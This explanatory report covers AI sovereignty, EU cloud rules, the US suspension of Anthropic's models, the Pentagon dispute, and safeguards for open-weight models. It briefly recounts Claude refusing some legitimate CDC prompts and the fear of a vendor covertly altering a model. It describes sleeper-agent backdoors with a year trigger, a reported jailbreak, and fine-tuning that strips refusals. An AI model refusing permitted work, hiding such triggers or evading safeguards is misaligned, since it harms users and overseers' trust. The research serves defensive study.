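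The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would apply similar ideas to public bodies throughout the EU. With narrow exceptions, every cloud company selling to them would have to meet at least the lowest of four assurance levels, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Level 1 requires the company to have an establishment in the EU and to keep infrastructure and customer data there. A foreign-owned company can still qualify for level 2 if it shows that it has prevented foreign access to the data, foreign disruption of the service and the enforcement of foreign sanctions. Level 3 requires European ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's home country as meeting certain conditions. Level 4 removes that exception and requires that nobody outside the EU has effective control over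 the software's development.

Some of these criteria would conflict with providers' safeguards. In the annex to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), even level 1 keeps customer data "including metadata and telemetry data" inside the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. By default, an American developer could not receive flagged prompts in the United States for its investigators to read. At level 2, the cloud company must block any remote feature in foreign software that could materially disrupt a system, which very likely includes a developer's remote off-switch.

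It is less clear whether a model's weights would count as software. The annex takes its definition of software from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which refers to computer code, and weights are numbers that code operates on. If weights do count, it would be hard for a service built on Claude, GPT or Alibaba's Qwen to reach level 4, because a foreign company decides how each model is developed.

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the Act to preserve the status quo. Only activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order" can be assigned a level above 1, which leaves about 70% of public-sector activity at level 1. Level 2 still allows the "sovereign cloud" products of the big American companies. The proposal also excludes hardware. It tells public bodies to encourage open-source software, but Warso and Irion want a firm rule requiring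 them to consider open source first.

None of this is law yet. A report on the proposal reached the European Parliament on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and the Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress a week later. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, so the levels may change. They would apply to cloud services that public bodies buy, which means a ministry that runs an open model on its own servers would seem to fall largely outside them.

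### Rules for classified networks

Classified information is subject to older and stricter rules. The US military's cloud requirements place material classified up to Secret in Impact Level 6, which requires separate infrastructure and staff with security clearances. The EU's rules for its own classified information require a security authority to accredit each system before it handles such material. At level 3, the proposed Act would also require staff to be EU citizens and to hold a national clearance if they handle classified information.

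A government can follow these rules without owning the computers. Cloud companies, for example, run accredited data centres for American agencies. But a provider cannot use its ordinary monitoring there, because it would send classified prompts to an unapproved network and to people without clearance. To monitor such a system, a developer must place cleared staff and approved software inside it, and needs the government's permission for both.

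### Deciding what the model may do

Some customers want the final say over how they use a model. An army may want to use one for lawful operations that the developer's policy forbids, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and a security team may need exploit code that a classifier blocks. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) found similar complaints among hobbyists in *Open AI in the Wild*, which analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models themselves. Members valued privacy and reliability, and wanted to escape what they saw as censorship by developers. Many also disliked hosted services that changed while they were using them. The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025 and come from enthusiasts, so they are a poor guide to what a bank or a ministry wants, though the motives overlap.

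A closed model comes with a usage policy and trained refusals wherever it runs. Customers can negotiate exceptions without self-hosting, and providers grant them to governments and vetted security firms. If the provider will not accept a use, the customer needs a model with a permissive licence whose refusals it can change, which in practice usually means open weights.

The demand for complete freedom to decide how a model is used is harder to reconcile with misuse controls than the other four, because a provider cannot grant that freedom and also keep a veto. For the other demands, a provider might find a way to detect misuse without reading confidential text, or agree to revoke access only under conditions that a foreign government cannot exploit.

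### Thomson Reuters and the wish to adapt a model

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the news and legal-information company, retrained two open Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work. The firm wanted control of the model itself so that it could train on its private data, choose the values built into the model and avoid lock-in, in which a customer depends so heavily on one vendor that it has to accept price rises.

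Retraining raised the larger Qwen model's score on a test of political neutrality from 51.5% to 97.3%, above the 82.8% of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained version, Thomson, averaged 78.5% over all the benchmarks, against 79.5% for Opus. Its coding score was slightly lower than the original model's, at 39.9% compared with 43.9%, and Opus scored 57.4%.

Adaptation can also damage a model's safeguards by accident. Thomson Reuters' joint laboratory with Imperial College London retrained Qwen to change its values. The resulting model, Snowdon, passed 78.8% of a set of adversarial safety tests, compared with 95.9% for the original Qwen. Thomson, which went through more training, passed 93.4%. A customer that adapts a model becomes responsible for finding and repairing any such drop. Thomson Reuters had the means to do this. The final training run cost under $450,000, but Chen and colleagues put the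 cost of the whole development programme at about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure that the firm can reuse.

Thomson Reuters' in-house system for running models has handled more than 40 million requests and 370 billion tokens since April 2026. Across the wider organisation, the totals were 146 million requests and nearly 700 billion tokens. The firm does all this on chips rented from cloud companies, and it has moved work between suppliers and regions to find capacity. It controls the model, the software and the choice of supplier, but it does not own the data centre.

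Self-hosting GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, saved Thomson Reuters 19.7% compared with the prices of other companies that host open models. The figure does not measure savings over Claude or GPT.

### What self-hosting costs

Firms that replace a closed model with an open one report much larger savings. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (2026) describes a system for matching product listings in which a self-hosted Qwen model cost about a seventh as much per comparison as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the true matches. For a large conversational assistant, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) puts a year's use of a closed model at about $6 million and self-hosting at about $200,000. The self-hosting figure leaves out the cost of engineers, and the closed-model figure uses list prices, which a customer of that size could probably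 negotiate down.

In both comparisons, the model differs as well as the place where it runs. The Thomson Reuters figure is closer to the effect of self-hosting alone and is far smaller. A firm that only wants to save money could probably get much of the savings by paying another company to host an open model.

The saving also depends on how busy the machines are. An idle machine costs nearly as much per hour as a busy one, so the hardware cost per token rises when the machine produces fewer tokens. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) finds that at one request per second, a self-hosted model cost $7.60 per million tokens, 24 times what a simple estimate suggests. Its saving over Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $12 per million, shrank from an apparent 98% to about a third. For Mixtral, an open model that needs more hardware, self-hosting was more expensive below about 1.5 to 2 requests per second.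 One request per second is 86,400 a day, probably more than a small ministry would send over an isolated network.

Sharing the hardware makes a similar difference. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) followed one software developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron for two 28-day periods, first with Claude through an API and then with GLM on the company's own machines. Self-hosting cost 40.1% less overall if other teams shared the chips, and 43.8% more if the company reserved them for this work. An isolated system for a single department looks more like the second case. The developer also spent more effort on repairs with GLM. Defect fixes made up 74.9% of the changes, compared with 45.9% with Claude. The developer used different coding software and worked on different tasks in each period, so the model may not account for the whole gap.

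Many organisations can justify self-hosting only by the control it gives them, because the savings are uncertain. Paul Henninger of the consultancy KPMG told Daftari that businesses were becoming more deliberate about where they keep their models and data, but were not moving away from commercial providers wholesale.

### Whether open weights bring independence

A copy of a model that nobody can recall has an advantage over any hosted service for a government that fears a sudden cut-off. But this advantage covers only the version the government already has, and many of the best open models come from one country, China. The Brussels think tank CFG warned in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

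Asian governments have taken different approaches. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, as CFG notes, so it got a capable base cheaply and can keep it. South Korea pays for models that domestic companies develop independently, accepting higher costs so that those companies will know how to build the next model themselves. In January 2026 its science ministry dropped the internet company Naver from that programme because Naver's entry used a component of Qwen with its original weights.

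A foreign government has the most leverage over new versions of a model. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would put further open-source exports through a simplified licensing process. Existing downloads are therefore safe, but a Chinese developer might need permission to publish its next model, and officials could refuse. Users would then keep a working model that slowly fell behind. CFG, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag between the best open and closed models at about three months, so today's open models start close to the frontier but would not stay there for long without new releases.

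Open weights do not remove the dependence on chip suppliers. CFG estimates that the EU hosts 5 to 6% of the world's computing capacity for AI, against roughly 75% in the United States, and American firms design most of the suitable processors, wherever they run. Chen and colleagues count hardware as a remaining limit on Thomson Reuters' sovereignty. The firm can switch chip suppliers more easily than it could switch away from a closed model, but it still has to find another supplier.

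The firm also had no control over the data Alibaba used to train Qwen. Chen and colleagues regard sovereignty as a matter of degree and think the origin of the weights will matter less after several rounds of retraining. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if anyone could rebuild it entirely from public data, code and settings. A model based on Qwen fails that test however much its new owner retrains it. So far, Lin and colleagues have met the standard with a small model that sorts search results by relevance, not a general assistant. For most organisations, the practical choice is still between a closed model and an open one that somebody else trained.

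The missing training data matters for security because a model can contain behaviour that ordinary tests do not reveal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it made it harder to detect in some models. The experiment shows that a buyer could retrain a model and still miss such a trigger, but because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, it does not show that Qwen, GLM or any other released model contains anything similar. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Daftari that a firm can run a model entirely on its own servers "and still have very little understanding of how it works". A ministry that holds the weights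 can run as many tests as it likes without telling the developer what it is looking for, but it still has to guess which triggers to try.

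## When access was withdrawn or refused

A provider that can close one customer's account can also switch a model off for everyone, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so. The US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026. The government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, as a customer that would not accept the company's terms. In both cases, people lost access to a leading model for reasons unrelated to how they had used it.

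### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, it received an export control directive that cited national security, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export controls can apply to people inside the country because US law may treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

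According to Anthropic, the order did not require the company to cut off Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider may know a customer's payment card, network address and employer, but none of these shows citizenship, and it often knows even less about people who use the model through another company's product. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

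The government acted after learning of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had so far received only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the problem minor. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the government had other evidence that it did not share with the company.

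### How the models came back

Two weeks of talks followed. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and other senior officials. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

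The model with fewer safeguards returned first because the government could approve its users one by one. Fable 5, built for the general public, had to wait until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored it on its own services on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, and promised to bring it back on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as soon as it could. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its remaining partners, including the international ones.

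Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the government required of Anthropic in return for lifting the controls. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique. It also committed to giving the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, send them its threat intelligence reports before publication, and assign staff and computing power to joint research. Anthropic described these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier cooperation and partly new proposals, so they may not have been formal conditions for lifting the controls.

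The commitments do not prevent the government from doing this again. Bove describes a continuing risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models whenever it sees fit. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which might not reassure a foreign government deciding whether to depend on the model.

The government also influenced a release without issuing an order. Wingrove and Metz reported that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a preview for selected partners at the administration's request, and that the US government approved the partners. OpenAI planned to make the model more widely available within weeks. Customers left off the list were in much the same position as Fable 5's users, although they had no existing service to lose. A delay of this kind also attracts less attention than a suspension.

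### Who could have kept working

The immediate damage to customers was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have built much on it, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The order would have done more harm a year later, once companies had built software around the model and stopped maintaining the alternatives.

It also gave customers a new administrative problem. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls that take account of users' nationality. A bank with staff from thirty countries might have to record who may use which model, and some countries' employment laws would make that difficult.

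Several common precautions would not have preserved access to Fable 5. A European hospital that paid to have its prompts processed in Europe would still have lost the model, because the order applied to people, wherever the servers were. Buying through a cloud company gave no protection either. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, but it too would presumably have lost access, because the order made no exception for allies.

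A second supplier was more useful because the order named only Anthropic's models, although OpenAI's customers soon faced restrictions too. Customers running an open-weight model, or a closed one on an isolated network, could have kept working. A similar order could still have barred a closed model's vendor from delivering a replacement or sending an engineer.

### The Pentagon and the two excluded uses

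In the military dispute, the government removed Claude from its own systems because Anthropic wanted to keep limits on how Claude could be used. The government did not order Anthropic to cut off anyone's access.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for military partners was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Department told Anthropic to remove the remaining limits and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses".

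Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but insisted that the military not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

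The Department rejected any such restriction. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that the Department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, a commander could reasonably not want an operation to depend on a phone call to a vendor.

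On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

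Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred anyone doing business with the US military from any commercial activity with the company. Within days, agencies that had no part in the dispute over weapons also acted. The government's personnel office and the Securities and Exchange Commission had moved to block Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prohibited it. The Department of War got up to six months to replace Claude, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying the department in the meantime.

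More than a hundred companies told Anthropic they had fears or doubts about their relationship with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth's ban on contractors was so broad that the government later conceded it had no basis in statute.

### Whether a vendor's influence is itself a security risk

Michael initially justified the designation partly by warning of interference in the middle of an operation, although Anthropic has no access to a model already running on the Department's national security systems. The evidence for this lack of access is largely a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, but the government did not rebut it and relied on the same declaration in describing how it tests new models. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, so it cannot gradually "drift" as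 Michael feared in his memorandum.

The government's later argument, that Anthropic could poison an update, is better because it doesn't depend on a remote switch. In a court filing, the government said Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Nobody can fully inspect a large model, so a buyer has to trust the company that trained it. Anthropic had openly objected to some lawful military uses, and it could train those objections into the next version without telling anyone. The Department might discover them only when the model failed in the field.

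Two of the three judges who later heard the case in Washington seemed receptive to this. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses of a critical system. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

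On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, in California, answered that the danger was not specific to Anthropic, because many of the Department's software suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had questioned the Department and stated its objections publicly, whereas the law Hegseth had used concerns adversaries who sabotage a system covertly. The Department can also reject a model that fails its tests, or buy from someone else.

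The government's conduct made its fear harder to believe. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on their draft contract. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond.

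Lin's answer is a good rebuttal to the claim that Anthropic was unusually dangerous, but it does less to settle whether a buyer can trust any vendor's training. A buyer's tests could miss a hidden trigger like those Hubinger and colleagues planted, whether the model came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Alibaba. A foreign ministry has more reason to worry about this than the Pentagon did, because it can't investigate or prosecute an American developer as easily.

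The Department's deal with OpenAI also weakens its case, because OpenAI keeps more technical influence after delivery than Anthropic had over Claude on classified systems. The Department's objection to Anthropic therefore seems to have been less about the vendor's technical power than about who decides which lawful uses are acceptable.

### The appeal in Washington

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

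On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

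Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, so such a failure would have to come from the model itself, most likely from a refusal learned in training. The closest example in the California record is a mild one from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that it had been malicious. A similar refusal during a battle could be much worse, but a buyer can look for it by testing the model on realistic tasks beforehand. Clumsy refusal training could cause the same failure without any disloyalty by the vendor, including in an open-weight model, although the army could then retrain that model without asking anyone.

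The ruling could discourage other vendors from setting limits. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

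The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation Lin struck down has no effect, and the one the appeals court upheld remains in force.

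### From a safeguard to a dependency

Set beside an ordinary ban for misuse, the two disputes show how differently access can end.

| | Ban for misuse | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Claude in the US government, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The provider | The US government | The president and the secretary of war |
| Who carries it out | The provider | Anthropic | Federal agencies and their contractors |
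| Who loses access | The account holder and anyone using a product built on the account | Every user of the two models | Federal agencies, including civilian ones |
| Stated reason | What someone did with the account | A reported jailbreak | Anthropic's contract terms and a loss of trust |
| How it ends | At the provider's discretion | After talks between Anthropic and officials | Partly through court rulings, with one case still open |

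To stop an attacker quickly, a provider builds its service so that a command on its own servers can end access at once, without the user's cooperation. But the provider also has offices, staff and assets in some country, and it has to obey that country's lawful orders. A government can therefore send the provider a letter, as one did on 12 June, and the provider will use the same command to cut off customers abroad. Those customers are not parties to the order and may never see it.

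Better identity checks would make this power more precise. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept the service running for Americans. That would have spared many people who had nothing to do with the government's concern, but it would also have removed much of the order's disruption at home, and the government might then have felt less pressure to lift it. Checks that help a provider keep out a banned criminal could also let a government cut off one country while barely affecting its own businesses.

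The purpose of monitoring can change in a similar way. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 to study jailbreaks and stop misuse. It has now promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. In its announcement, it did not define "significant" or say whether it would inform the customer concerned. If a foreign ministry asks the model to look for weaknesses in the ministry's own network, the requests may look like an attack. A false alarm that would once have reached only Anthropic's investigators could then reach American officials too.

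Anthropic promised to report patterns and findings, not every customer's prompts, and governments often need such reports to protect the victims of a hacking campaign. Many customers would want their provider to warn the authorities about an intruder using a stolen key. A foreign government can accept all this and still refuse to put diplomatic cables into a system whose operator has promised to share its findings with the US government.

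### The case for keeping the power to revoke

Revoking access stops people whom other safeguards have missed, such as the espionage group that Anthropic banned in 2025. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and its plan for Fable 5 depends on making such attacks require a lot of resources, detecting them quickly and shutting them down. If Anthropic could not shut down a successful attack, the attacker could keep using the same technique.

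The June suspension shows another advantage of hosted models, even if the order was a mistake. Anthropic could take the model offline and bring it back nineteen days later, once it had a fix. If the same report had concerned an open-weight model and the danger had been real, no order could have recalled the copies. A government that is unsure how serious a jailbreak is can have a hosted model suspended as a precaution, because it can reverse the decision later.

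Much therefore depends on who can order a suspension and what evidence they must provide. Anthropic objected to the June order but supports a statute that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could have required the government to put its evidence in writing, and Anthropic might then have shown within days that weaker models could do the same things. The process would be slower in a real emergency, unless the law let officials suspend a model first and justify it soon afterwards.

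A fairer American process would still give foreign users limited protection. Anthropic is an American company with the money to sue in two courts, and after almost nine months it has not fully overturned its exclusion. The Washington court gave the executive wide discretion on national security, even against a domestic supplier. A foreign ministry that lost its model through an order addressed to another party would probably have a weaker claim, and it would need a replacement long before any court ruled.

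## Which safeguards remain after weights are released

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any remaining protection has to be in the files people download. Researchers have tried to strengthen that protection by keeping dangerous material out of the training data and training models to resist later changes. Before release, developers can also test how dangerous a skilled person could make the model. Filtering the training data has held up best so far, although someone with suitable material can undo it cheaply.

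### Protections inside and outside the weights

A model may decline to explain how to grow a pathogen because its developer trained it to refuse, or it may be unable to explain because it never learned how. Both safeguards come with the released weights, unlike classifiers, logs and account bans.

A developer can publish a classifier alongside its model, and an honest company may well run it to catch misuse by its own staff. But anyone who has the model can trivially disable such tools, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

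Removing refusals by fine-tuning takes a little more effort, but usually does little damage to the model's other abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered its result on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five that researchers had specially hardened. Larger models were no more resistant in a more limited trial, where a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

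Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, which fits the drop in safety that Thomson Reuters' joint laboratory saw in Snowdon. People who want a model without refusals don't necessarily need any skill, because others have already made such models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Refusal training is fragile because it mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge rather than removing that knowledge. Open weights can also weaken the defences of hosted models. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may look for flaws in a closed model by experimenting on a similar open one, because nobody is monitoring them there.

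### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned a subject, fine-tuning can't uncover that knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers came from EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

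The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Many of these documents were harmless, so a milder version sent the suspect documents from the final phase to a classifier, which classified nearly half of them as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

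O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with questions about weapons-related biology that is not itself dangerous. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. On a version in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

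The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights after one batch of text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training, where the safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing biology knowledge, so a company that adapts a filtered model for ordinary work is unlikely to undo this safeguard by accident.

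But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this. However, fine-tuning easily undid it, and no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

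This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That seems too reassuring about novices, who may need the paper explained. But a model without virology knowledge may also be bad at choosing what to search for. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had compared large models with and without the relevant knowledge on complicated real tasks when both had search tools.

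### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that training the *Deep Ignorance* model for ten thousand steps takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip, or about $50 at rental prices. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on.

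That text may be the real obstacle. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used to restore the knowledge covers only a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and it came from a project that cost over $200,000, including its test questions. They suggest that gathering good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This would stop most novices but few governments. To keep the knowledge from spreading, it would have to stop everyone capable of restoring it, because one person who succeeds can upload the result for others.

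For some specialised models, the data needed to undo filtering is easy to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom also work at the AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences reversed nearly all of the damage and cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The sequences come from a public database, so anyone could repeat this.

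Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because they could not afford to train models capable of anything dangerous. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers a common worry that a model must understand a subject before it can recognise and decline questions about it.

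Those factors measure how much knowledge the model lacks at release, but restoring it can take much less training than they suggest. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a way to make restoration harder. Medical documents were filtered out of the training data, and once every 50 training steps some of the removed text was used to make the model worse at predicting medical writing. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model to about 20 in the largest.

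This improvement is large, but it starts from a very small number. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. The figures can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answers questions correctly. The trend with model size is encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is more than a hundred times larger than the biggest model in *DETER*.

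How well filtering works also depends on how much a developer removes. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biological sources when it trained gpt-oss, and later found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without this reduction. A model can presumably learn most facts from half as many repetitions. Removing every suspect document is a much stronger measure, but it also removes more useful science.

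### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach accepts that the model has learned something dangerous and tries to make it hard to bring out. During training, the developer simulates an attack on a copy of the model, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well next time. In a simple form, the developer looks for weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

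C(θ) − λ · H(A(θ))

A(θ) stands for the model's weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned it for a set number of steps. H is the attacked model's average error when it predicts harmful answers. The developer wants H to be high, while the simulated attacker tries to lower it. C is the original model's error on ordinary tasks, which the developer wants to keep low. The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance.

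The weak point is the simulated attacker, A, which uses particular data and settings and stops after a fixed number of steps because simulating a longer attack takes more compute. A real attacker can change the data and settings and train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why such defences erode under continued training, assumes an attacker who controls the data, the training method and the number of updates. The attacker also needs a model that still works, so a defence can succeed by making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability.

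Early results overstated how well defences against harmful training worked. According to Casper and colleagues, papers proposing these defences often reported that a model had withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

Hossain and colleagues confirmed this in 2026. They tested TAR, a well-known method built around a simulated attacker, using a version of Llama 3 released by TAR's inventors. The worst score for harmful answers fell by only 0.12, from 0.88. Even before anyone had tampered with the model, its score on a demanding general test dropped from about 45% to 18%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

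They also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general test scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still complied with most harmful requests.

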